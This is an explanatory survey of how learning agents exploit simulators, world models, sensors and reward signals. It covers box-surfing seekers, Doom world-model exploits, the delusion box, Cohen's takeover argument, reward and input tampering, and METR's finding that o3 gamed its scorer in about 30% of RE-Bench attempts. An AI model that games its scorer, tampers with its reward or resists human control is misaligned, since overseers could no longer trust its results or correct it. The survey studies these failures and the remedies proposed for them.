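A shadow's position depends on the light as well as the body. If a hand is 30 cm above a table, its shadow is 30 cm to one side when the light falls at 45° to the table, and about 17 cm to one side at 60°. Moving the lamp would move the shadow while the robot stayed still, but a robot trained under a fixed lamp would never see this. Ego-Foresight would probably include the shadow in *h*ₐ, because the planned actions predict it as reliably as they predict the arm. Nunes and colleagues do not report a test with shadows.

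A delay usually reveals that one robot is copying another, but slow, regular movements can make the delay hard to detect. If a robot waves its arm smoothly back and forth every four seconds and a copy follows 0.2 seconds later, the positions of the two arms have a correlation of 0.95. Unpredictable pauses and changes of direction make the delay easier to detect.

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, put a robot in front of a mirror. It waved its hand left and right with random pauses and learned to predict where the largest moving object in its camera image would appear. It then added up evidence that its own actions were producing what it saw. For one coordinate, each observation contributed

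−½(*e*²/σ² + ln σ² + ln 2π) + ln *P*(contingent),

where *e* is the prediction error, σ is the expected size of that error, and *P*(contingent) is the estimated probability that the visual movement came from the robot's action. A classifier trained beforehand on the robot's own waving supplied this probability. If σ is 0.05, an error of 0.2 makes an observation about 2,750 times less likely than an error of 0.02 does.

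The robot identified its reflection as itself in all 100 runs, ten from each of ten positions. It learned nothing useful from a similar robot that made the same movements at different times, and correctly judged that the other robot was not itself. It also rejected a person who tried to copy it, apparently because even small delays and differences counted against a match. Lanillos and colleagues expect a perfectly synchronised copy to pass as the robot itself, but do not report a separate test of one.

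When the robot studied by Lanillos and colleagues identifies its reflection as itself, it shows only that it is causing the movement it sees. The mirror test for animals requires more, because the animal has to use the reflection to find a mark on its own body. Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that their robot could not do this, since it had not learned to connect touch with the reflection. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) describes self-recognition in most earlier robot studies as "largely engineered".

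The humanoid experiment did not include a copying robot either. In the simulation with two robots, the researchers paired poses at random. A copying robot with the same pose and heading would be especially difficult for this method, which removes each body's position and size before comparing the outlines. The two outlines would be almost identical, and the robot would have to guess which body was its own.

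Mirrors can also disrupt robots that are not trying to recognise themselves. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five control systems on eight simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks, with mirrors beside the robot or a mirrored tabletop. Without mirrors, the systems succeeded in 60.8% to 72.5% of attempts. With mirrors, their average success rates fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot through software tools, had the smallest drop.

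A mirror is also a physical obstacle, so the researchers tested two of the systems with plain panels of the same shape in place of the upright mirrors. In 120 matched attempts, one system failed with two mirrors but succeeded with the panels 42 times, and did the opposite only three times, so reflections caused much of the trouble. On the mirrored tabletop, another system's success rate across three tasks fell from 97.8% to 4.4%, and in 95.6% of attempts it closed and lifted an empty gripper. Two other systems also did worse with mirrors on a real arm. Their success rates on the mirrored tabletop fell from 77.5% to 27.5% and from 60% to 10%.

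## Exploiting the simulator or the body

The robots in the last section had to discover what their bodies could do. In a simulator, a program determines what a body can do, and mistakes in the program may allow movements that no real body could make. Training favours whatever raises the score, so agents often find these mistakes before their designers do.

### Seekers that rode on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. At each step, hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 point otherwise. Seekers get the opposite score. The arena contains boxes and ramps, which agents can grab or lock in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, and agents earn no points for touching objects.

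After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before the seekers could move. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last strategy, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

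The simulator's movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is on the ground. The grab action binds the agent to the nearest object. A seeker that grabs the box it is standing on and then moves therefore takes the box along. A person could not move a box by walking on top of it, because their feet would push the box backwards as hard as they pushed the person forwards.

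The fault here was in the designed boundary between agent and environment. The designers meant "move" to represent walking, but they gave the agents a force that needs nothing to push against. A seeker can control the box under it in this simulator, so it makes no mistake in treating the box as controllable. The policy also receives the agent's own position and velocity separately from everything else, so it does not have to learn which body is its own.

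The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes than a single hider did, but the hiders' average reward kept falling, probably because smaller teams often ran out of time.

### Evolved bodies and faulty physics

Agents can exploit a simulator without representing themselves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary the designs that score best. One account concerns creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. They were made of connected blocks, and a small network turned readings from their limbs into forces at their joints.

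Some of his swimmers moved at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each short time step, so its errors grow with faster motion. For a part that swings like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²*h*², where ω measures how fast the part swings and *h* is the length of the step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a part with ω = 1 gains about 1% in energy over one second, and a part with ω = 10 gains about 170%. A real part would gain no energy this way, but in the simulator the twitching supplied extra energy for swimming.

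Nick Cheney and colleagues found a different fault when they evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Longer steps let a falling cell sink further into the ground before the simulator pushed it back out. At 1 metre per second, a cell can sink 1 millimetre in a one-millisecond step and 1 centimetre in a ten-millisecond step. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which sank, bounced back and vibrated their way across the ground.

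In this second case, the number of cells was supposed to describe only the robot's body, but it also determined the simulator's time step. Evolution could therefore change how accurately the program computed the robot's surroundings. Neither kind of creature needed a self-model to exploit the simulator, since selection acted only on how far or how fast it moved. The exploits were possible because the designers had not fully separated the creature's body from the simulator.

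### A body that training can change

In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) deliberately let training change a simulated robot's body. He put the robot's leg sizes in the same list of adjustable numbers as its policy weights. In each generation, the algorithm tried 192 variations of this list, tested each in 16 episodes, and shifted the list towards the variations that scored well. The leg sizes stayed fixed during an episode, so the policy could not change them.

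One robot was a four-legged "ant" with 36 adjustable leg measurements. Another was a two-legged walker, which had to cross either nearly flat ground or a harder course with obstacles and pits. Ha allowed each measurement to change by up to 75% in either direction, and kept the motor joints and the density of the materials unchanged.

He also tested whether the walker could manage with less material. During training, he multiplied its reward by

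1 + log(original leg area / new leg area).

If the logarithm is natural, legs with 8% of the original area multiply the reward by 3.5. In one run on the easy course, an agent with legs this small scored 323 before the adjustment, so it earned about 1,140 in training. An agent trained without the adjustment had legs with 33% of the original area and scored 359, which the adjustment would have raised to about 760. The adjustment therefore made it worthwhile to give up some walking performance for smaller legs.

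The table gives average scores over ten training runs, without the adjustment. A score above 300 counts as solving either of the walker's tasks.

| Task | Original body | Learned body | Learned body, with smaller legs rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,139 | 5,267 | not tested |
| Walker, easy course | 345 | 354 | 330 |
| Walker, hard course | 300 | 326 | 312 |

The ant improved most, and in the run Ha describes in detail, nearly all its leg parts became longer and thinner. Letting the body change also made learning faster. In one comparison on the hard course, the walker solved the task in under 1,400 generations, compared with just under 4,600 with a fixed body.

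Ha does not present these bodies as exploits, but he warns that his method can produce unrealistic designs if nothing limits the measurements. The limits clearly mattered, because on the easy course all four leg widths ended at exactly the minimum, a quarter of the original, even without a reward for smaller legs. Nothing in the score favored stopping there. Ha suggests that design firms could add the strength of materials to such simulations. Without it, a simulated leg can carry any load, even if it would snap in reality. As with Cheney's robots, any flaw would lie in the designer's choice of what training may change and which consequences the simulator computes.

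### A controller trained inside a learned simulator

A learned forward model can also serve as the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tested this in *World Models* on a scenario from the video game Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs shot by monsters. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network then learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. This second network, the world model, replaced the game while a simple controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers learned to survive. Ha and Schmidhuber then tested the controller in the real game.

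In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting, or made fireballs fade as they formed. Moving does not put out fireballs in the real game, so the policy failed there.

The researchers could adjust the world model's randomness with a setting called temperature, τ. The table shows the average scores of controllers trained at five temperatures and how much those scores varied between games.

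| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

The controller trained at the lowest temperature scored almost the maximum in the world model and slightly less than random play in the real game. The world model gives probabilities for several possible continuations, such as a monster shooting or standing still. Temperature (τ) is usually applied by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a shot has a probability of 10% at τ = 1, its probability is about 1 in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1, 1.2% at τ = 0.5, and 12.9% at τ = 1.15.

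At τ = 0.1, the monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge. Almost any policy would have scored well, so the score there is weak evidence of whether the controller exploited anything. At higher temperatures, the monsters did shoot fireballs, and exploits became less reliable because a movement that extinguishes a fireball in one random continuation may fail in the next. Too much randomness made the simulated game so hard that the controller learned less, as the result at τ = 1.30 suggests. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a setting to tune, and only tests in the real game can show which value is best.

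Randomness in the agent's actions can have the opposite effect. *WoVR+* (2026) reports that overly random actions worsened errors in a world model for robots because they disrupted the policy's smooth movements.

Both boundaries were wrong in the Doom experiment. The forward model's learned boundary included fireballs among the things the player's movement could affect. Confounding can't explain this error, since the model learned from random actions. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute such errors mainly to the controller reaching situations unlike those in the recordings. Once the model replaced the game, its error became part of the training setup.

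The designed boundary was also faulty because the controller received the world model's hidden state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. In the real game, this state only summarises past frames and helps predict the next one, but inside the world model it determines what happens next, and the controller's actions change it.

### Robots that succeed only in imagination

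Researchers now train robots in a similar way, using world models that generate video. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a case in which the world model predicts a successful grasp, but the robot misses the object when it carries out the same actions. They warn that training on such predictions encourages a policy to exploit the model's errors.

The comparison used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The policies began with very little imitation training, and every method could use 2,500 recorded attempts for each of the four task groups. WMPO, an earlier method, trains a policy inside a video world model without special protection against the model's errors. The figures are success rates in LIBERO itself, which stands in for the real world here.

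| Method | All four groups | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning in LIBERO | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WMPO raised the overall success rate by about 10 points, so training in an imperfect world model still helped. But it achieved nothing on long tasks. Jiang and colleagues explain that the model builds each prediction on its earlier ones, so small errors accumulate. If each step had a 99% chance of being right, all 100 steps of a prediction would be right only 37% of the time.

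This is indirect evidence of exploitation, because the comparison doesn't include the success rates that the world models predicted. A separate network also judges success from the generated images, so a false success could come from that network instead of the predicted movement. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) provides a more direct comparison. On four tasks, agents that could not correct their world models by trying out their own policies kept predicting high rewards even when their real attempts earned little.

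*Dream-MPC* (2026), however, found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task in which an agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. The agent planned just a short way ahead and replanned at every step, which probably gave errors little time to grow.

### Is the reward to blame?

A simpler explanation for all these cases is that the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Sims's first land creatures fit this explanation well. He rewarded their average speed over the ground, and evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Their falling broke no law of physics. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

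*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) also supports this explanation with a theoretical result. It calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. Suppose a model of a maze wrongly predicts that an agent can reach the goal in three steps by going through a wall, while the way around takes seven. The model ranks going through the wall above going around, but going around is better in the real maze. Reward hacking is the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions in one environment.

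The paper proves that every exploitable model has a counterpart in reward hacking. The proof constructs a reward for whatever the bad policy does more often than the good one in the real environment. In the maze, this would mean rewarding the agent for walking into the wall. The reverse does not hold. If a designer wants an agent to press one button but rewards it for pressing another, a wrong prediction about what the buttons do cannot produce the same mistake, because the reward depends only on the press. Reward misspecification is therefore the broader category in this formal sense.

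In the Doom experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber wanted the controller to survive as long as possible, and they rewarded survival time both in the world model and in the real game. The controller that scored best in the world model failed in the real game because the model was wrong about fireballs, not because a designer had written the wrong reward.

The boundary account adds a practical test, which is whether the behaviour would still earn the same reward outside the simulator.

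| Behaviour | Would it work outside the simulator? | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures fall over to gain speed | Yes | Letting them settle before measuring speed |
| Cheney's robots vibrate across the ground | No | Changes to the simulator and a minimum body size |
| Seekers ride on boxes | No | Nothing in the simulator, but the hiders learned to lock the boxes |
| The Doom controller extinguishes fireballs | No | More randomness in the world model |

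If the answer is yes, the designer should change the reward. If it is no, a better reward may not help. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) points out that people who judge simulated maze runs by how well they solve the task may prefer a run that goes through a wall, because it is faster, and this would reinforce the exploit. If they instead judge which run is physically realistic, they will reject the one that goes through the wall.

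The boundary account also has limits. It explains little about the falling creatures, and for the twitching swimmers, saying that the designed boundary is wrong explains only slightly more than saying that the physics is wrong. The account explains more when a designer can name something the agent should not have been able to reach, such as the simulator's clock or the world model's hidden state.

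Some cases are also hard to classify. Lehman and colleagues list misspecified goals separately from exploited software bugs, but they count one failure of simulated physics as a misspecified goal. An evolutionary algorithm had to arrange carbon atoms to minimize their energy, and it placed them all at the same point because nothing in the energy model prevented this. Changing the energy formula corrects both the goal and the simulated physics.

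### Repairs and their costs

Designers can patch a simulator once they know about a mistake. Cheney's group increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, recalculated the time steps and set a minimum number of cells. These changes removed the vibrating robots, but the minimum also ruled out any useful robot with fewer cells. Fixing one mistake may also expose another. After the physicists in the carbon project stopped atoms from overlapping, evolution produced another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

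Learned models are harder to patch because nobody wrote the faulty rule. A common defence is pessimism, which penalises an agent for entering situations where the model is uncertain, or keeps its policy close to the recorded data. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related method that stops a simulated run when it no longer resembles the recordings. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that pessimism limits exploration and makes it harder for an agent to go beyond its data, even though going beyond the data is a main reason for using a world model.

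A model can also become more pessimistic without becoming more accurate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies robot world models that predict success too often. Training one on new failures reduced this excess by 12.4 percentage points, but the model also gave lower values to actions that did succeed. The paper's own method was better at telling good actions from bad ones, but it showed no statistically reliable benefit when a robot used the resulting predictions to choose among several actions.

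Planning less far ahead limits the damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, over a wide enough range of policies, a model is exploitable unless it ranks them exactly as the real environment does or gives them all the same value. But it also gives a horizon within which no reversal can exceed a chosen size ε:

*H* = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any next outcome, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. With an error of 1% and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends it to 101 steps, so the model must be a hundred times more accurate for the agent to plan about nine times as far ahead. The proof covers only environments with a finite number of states and actions. An agent with a short horizon can also miss rewards that take many steps to reach.

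Jiang and colleagues kept the long tasks but started some simulated runs near the critical moments, especially moments where the current policy had failed. The model then had fewer steps to predict before the robot reached the object. They also recorded only 1,500 of their 2,500 attempts before the policy had improved, then used the improved policy to collect the other 1,000 and update the world model. This requires returning to the real environment partway through training, which takes time and can damage a robot.

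Updating the world model may account for much of WoVR's advantage. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, WoVR beat WMPO by 17.5 points on three of the four groups of tasks. *HaWMPO* (2026) compared the two on the same groups without updating either world model, and WoVR led by only 4.1 points. HaWMPO's own method, which also leaves the model fixed and is designed to limit the effect of the model's errors, did 2.8 points better than WoVR. But the two studies trained their policies differently, so the smaller gap may have other causes.

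Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead repair the model using judgements of which of two simulated runs is more realistic. Their method starts these runs where several copies of the model disagree, as the four-legged robot of 2006 chose actions that would distinguish between its body models. With 1,600 judgements, the share of moves the model predicted correctly in a 10 × 10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. With random starting points, it rose to 93.2%.

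Each judgement carries little information, so training a model from scratch took about a million of them to match 1,000 recorded moves. The judgements came from a program that knew the true rules rather than from people, who would make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty but did not test whether an agent trained in the repaired maze still tried to go through walls.

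## Exploiting the sensor or the reward signal

The Doom controller relied on a world model that was wrong about fireballs. An agent can also earn undeserved reward when the physics is right and the agent knows exactly what its actions do, by changing what a sensor records or how a program calculates the score without doing the task.

### A gripper in front of the camera

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on tasks without giving them a reward function. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The system looks for the reward function that best explains the person's choices so far, and the agent trains on that. The system then asks about the pairs of clips where it is least certain. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated figure learned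 a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

The method failed in a different way on a grasping task. The robot placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. If the camera hangs 100 cm above the object and the gripper stops 20 cm above the object, the gripper looks 25% larger than it would at the object's height, which is easy to miss in a bare simulated scene. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines that helped people judge depth.

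The gripper could change the image by lifting the object or by hovering in front of it, and the person's choices rewarded both. The agent could learn this without knowing about the camera or the person, because training reinforced whatever movements produced the image the person preferred. A real arm watched through one camera could win approval in the same way, so the simulated physics did not cause the problem.

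### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), consider an agent with complete control over its own observations. They divide its surroundings into an inner environment and a "delusion box" through which every observation passes. At each step, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program *d* to the box. The box applies *d* to the inner environment's observation *x*, and the agent receives the result, *o* = *d*(*x*). The box starts with a program that leaves *x* unchanged.

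Ring and Orseau compare four agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for asking what an ideal planner would do. The four agents differ in what they count as success:

| Agent | What it counts as success | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
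| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of the observation | Writes the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Writes the shortest series that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Writes a series that it can easily predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Avoids using the box consistently |

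The reinforcement-learning agent has to weigh the chance that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to this, and let *r* be its average reward without using the box, where 1 is the maximum. Trying the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

*p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

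If *r* is 0.5, it needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists, and if *r* is 0.9, about 91% sure. It may start sooner, because the calculation makes the most cautious assumptions about both choices.

The goal-seeking agent can need far less certainty to use the box. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If three false observations would satisfy the goal and reaching it without the box would take ten steps, the agent will use the box once *p* exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

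The knowledge-seeking agent has no such reason, because it learns nothing new about the inner environment from observations it wrote itself. An agent that maximised empowerment might well use the box, just as it would use the keypad.

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to replace only the reward and can still observe everything else. This matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case where the only alternative program always receives zero reward, a reinforcement-learning agent that knows its environment has the same best strategy as an agent that only tries to preserve its own code. This is because once the reinforcement-learning agent controls its reward, only a change to its program can reduce that reward.

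Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments rather than theorems. They assume that the agent has explored enough to learn about the box.

### Two explanations of the same reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent might discover such a shortcut by testing where its reward comes from. Cohen goes through the argument's assumptions in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

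"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two models explain all its past rewards equally well. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number in the camera image.

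Suppose the agent starts with 9:1 odds in favour of the distal model. Ten thousand ordinary rewards leave the odds unchanged, because both models predict them all. The agent then holds a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6, and receives a reward of 1. If each model allows a 1% chance of a surprise, this result is 99 times as likely under the proximal model. The odds in favour of the distal model fall from 9:1 to about 1:11.

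Like the dice in the corridor, the sheet of paper separates two quantities that had always varied together. It also makes the agent's learned boundary more accurate, because the agent can control the number in the camera image and that number determines the reward. The designer was relying on the agent to believe the less accurate model.

The argument needs six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
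2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its actions are varied enough to give it lasting control over its reward, if it finds the right plan.
6. It can beat less capable agents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the experiment with the paper. The other two lead to a much stronger conclusion, which Cohen and Hutter set out in The Decoder. The agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from accidents and human interference, so it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth.

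Several of the assumptions can fail. Cohen thinks the third fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a model of a computer on Earth that checks who won. The fourth can fail if the agent considers only its next few rewards. In the example above, the agent assigns the proximal model a 10% probability, and covering the camera would add 0.4 to each reward if that model is right. The expected gain is 0.04 per step, so giving up one unit of reward to test the model is worthwhile only if the agent plans to benefit for more than 25 steps.

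Cohen suggests making the fifth assumption fail by sealing the agent in a room with its human operator and having it value only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves. The agent could still mislead the operator, but it would gain nothing from events outside the room after the operator leaves.

A designer might also try covering the camera during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal model can be revised so that the reward equals the number in the image unless someone presses the button, which makes the model slightly more complicated. If designers could make it complicated enough, the third assumption would fail, and Cohen would like researchers to explore this possibility.

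No experiment has tested the whole argument, and its more extreme conclusion depends on the agent's abilities. Cohen himself expects that an agent unable to take control would avoid obvious tampering, because people would switch it off.

### Does the agent pursue reward at all?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that training with reward does not automatically produce an agent that wants reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

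His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In the simplest of these, the policy's adjustable numbers θ change by

Δθ = η *R* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, *R* is the reward that followed, and η is the learning rate. The gradient, ∇, points in the direction that makes *a* more likely. The reward only determines the size and sign of the change, and the policy never has to receive *R* as an input.

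Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. According to Turner, each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognising litter and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no habit of seeking button presses. It may have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting litter. Turner accepts that an agent could learn to press the button after hitting it by accident early in training, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands its effects.

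Turner also answers the argument that training selects for agents that obtain a lot of reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot receives reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward and seeking red objects.

Cohen answered this objection in his interview with Hear This Idea. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another must learn during each game what counts as success. It therefore has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could obtain far more reward than any person without trying to. In his view, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" has an enormous bias towards the distal model.

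The learning method also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection from the writer Gwern that many reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise for reward. Value iteration, for example, passes the value of a reward back to earlier states. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth about 35 now, so the agent will give up a nearby reward of 20 for it. Turner acknowledges that such a method can guarantee reward-maximising behaviour, but says the guarantee requires conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action. In 2023, he added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods.

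Turner's argument is most convincing for an agent that learns fixed habits and no longer receives a score after training, while Cohen's is stronger for an agent that keeps receiving a score and uses it to plan. Language models may be an intermediate case, since they are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how this would change their training. The gripper example doesn't show which argument is right, because a policy could learn the same behaviour without seeking reward for its own sake.

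### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to interfere with a reward. Reward function tampering changes the rule that turns information into a score, or the feedback that trains this rule. Input tampering changes the information the rule receives.

In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks, and enough space in the goal area for all four:

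| Behaviour | What is really in the goal area | What the rule receives | Rule | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 diamond | 1 diamond | Diamonds − rocks | 1 | 1 |
| Function tampering | 1 diamond, 3 rocks | 1 diamond, 3 rocks | Diamonds + rocks | 4 | −2 |
| Input tampering | Nothing | A picture of 10 diamonds | Diamonds − rocks | 10 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues class the delusion box as input tampering. Their examples of function tampering are rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, and a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run new code from inside the game. They suggest that a capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. The gripper is harder to classify. It changed the images, which looks like input tampering, but people's judgements of those images also trained the reward function.

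To find out where an agent might have a reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can influence what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. For the gripper, two of the paths would be

action → object's position → camera image → person's judgement → reward,

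action → gripper's position → camera image → person's judgement → reward.

An agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. In the corridor, no arrow leads from the agent's actions to the car, so the agent can't have such a reason to influence the car. In the gripper's diagram, the camera image lies on both paths, including the one that bypasses the object. This doesn't mean that the agent has a reason to tamper with the image or that it will, since its influence may be too weak to matter.

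The diagrams also show how a designer can draw the designed boundary in the wrong place. The designer may assume the reward comes from outside the agent, even when the agent's actions can affect the wires, files or images that produce it.

One remedy for function tampering is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. In the example, changing "minus rocks" to "plus rocks" would no longer help, because the current rule still scores one diamond and three rocks at −2. This remedy would not prevent the agent from feeding the rule a false picture of ten diamonds.

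Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy for input tampering in which the agent judges the state of the world in its own model instead of its raw observations. An agent meant to count diamonds would then count none if it knew it was looking at a picture of them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in simpler and more urgent ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The remedy depends on the learned boundary because the model must distinguish diamonds from pictures of them.

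### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues' *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes decoupled approval, a remedy that doesn't require the agent to know what is real. In approval-based training, a person or program rates how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account. The agent tries to maximise only this immediate rating, so it has no reason to tamper with later ratings, but an action can still corrupt its own rating.

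Uesato and colleagues have the policy choose two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and training changes only the probability of the rated action.

For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. Working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering makes any rating come out as 10. Under ordinary approval, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the ratings are:

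| Action the agent asks about | Rating if it works | Rating if it tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The false rating of 10 now contributes equally to both answers' averages, so the honest ratings determine which average is higher. As in the corridor, choosing one thing independently of another prevents the agent from crediting the wrong cause. The advantage of working shrinks if the agent tampers more often. When it tampers 90% of the time, the averages are 9.1 and 9, so the agent may need many more ratings to learn the difference.

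Decoupling fails if the corruption depends on what the agent asks about. If tampering produced a 10 only when the agent asked about tampering, the averages would be 1 for working and 5 for tampering. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers only certain kinds of corruption.

The experiment used a simulated three-dimensional world in which the agent could interfere with its own feedback. Uesato and colleagues compared decoupled agents with several others:

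- A "non-embedded" agent received feedback that it could not corrupt, and served as the ideal.
- Ordinary approval agents asked about the action they were taking.
- A standard reinforcement-learning agent received a penalty whenever a neural network detected tampering. The researchers had trained this detector on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour.

The decoupled agents differ from the ordinary approval agents only in the decoupling, so comparing them isolates its effect. Uesato and colleagues report that decoupled approval worked in this world even though tampering was possible.

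However, the ratings came from the non-embedded agent's network, which had already learned how valuable each action was. A person giving the ratings would have to judge the value of an action nobody had seen. In the grasping task, they would have to decide whether the gripper should close or rise while it was still blocking their view of the object, and decoupling would not let them see it.

### Language models and their scorers

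Language-model agents that write software often work on the same computer as the program that scores them, which gives them several ways to obtain a false result. They can write code that recognises particular tests and returns the expected answers, which Everitt and colleagues would not count as tampering because it does not interfere with the scoring program. They can also alter a clock that measures their code's speed, which is input tampering, or edit the scoring program, which is function tampering.

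METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured such behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 gamed its scorer in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the agent could see the scoring code there. If so, the rate depends heavily on the designed boundary, and a single figure for a model is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

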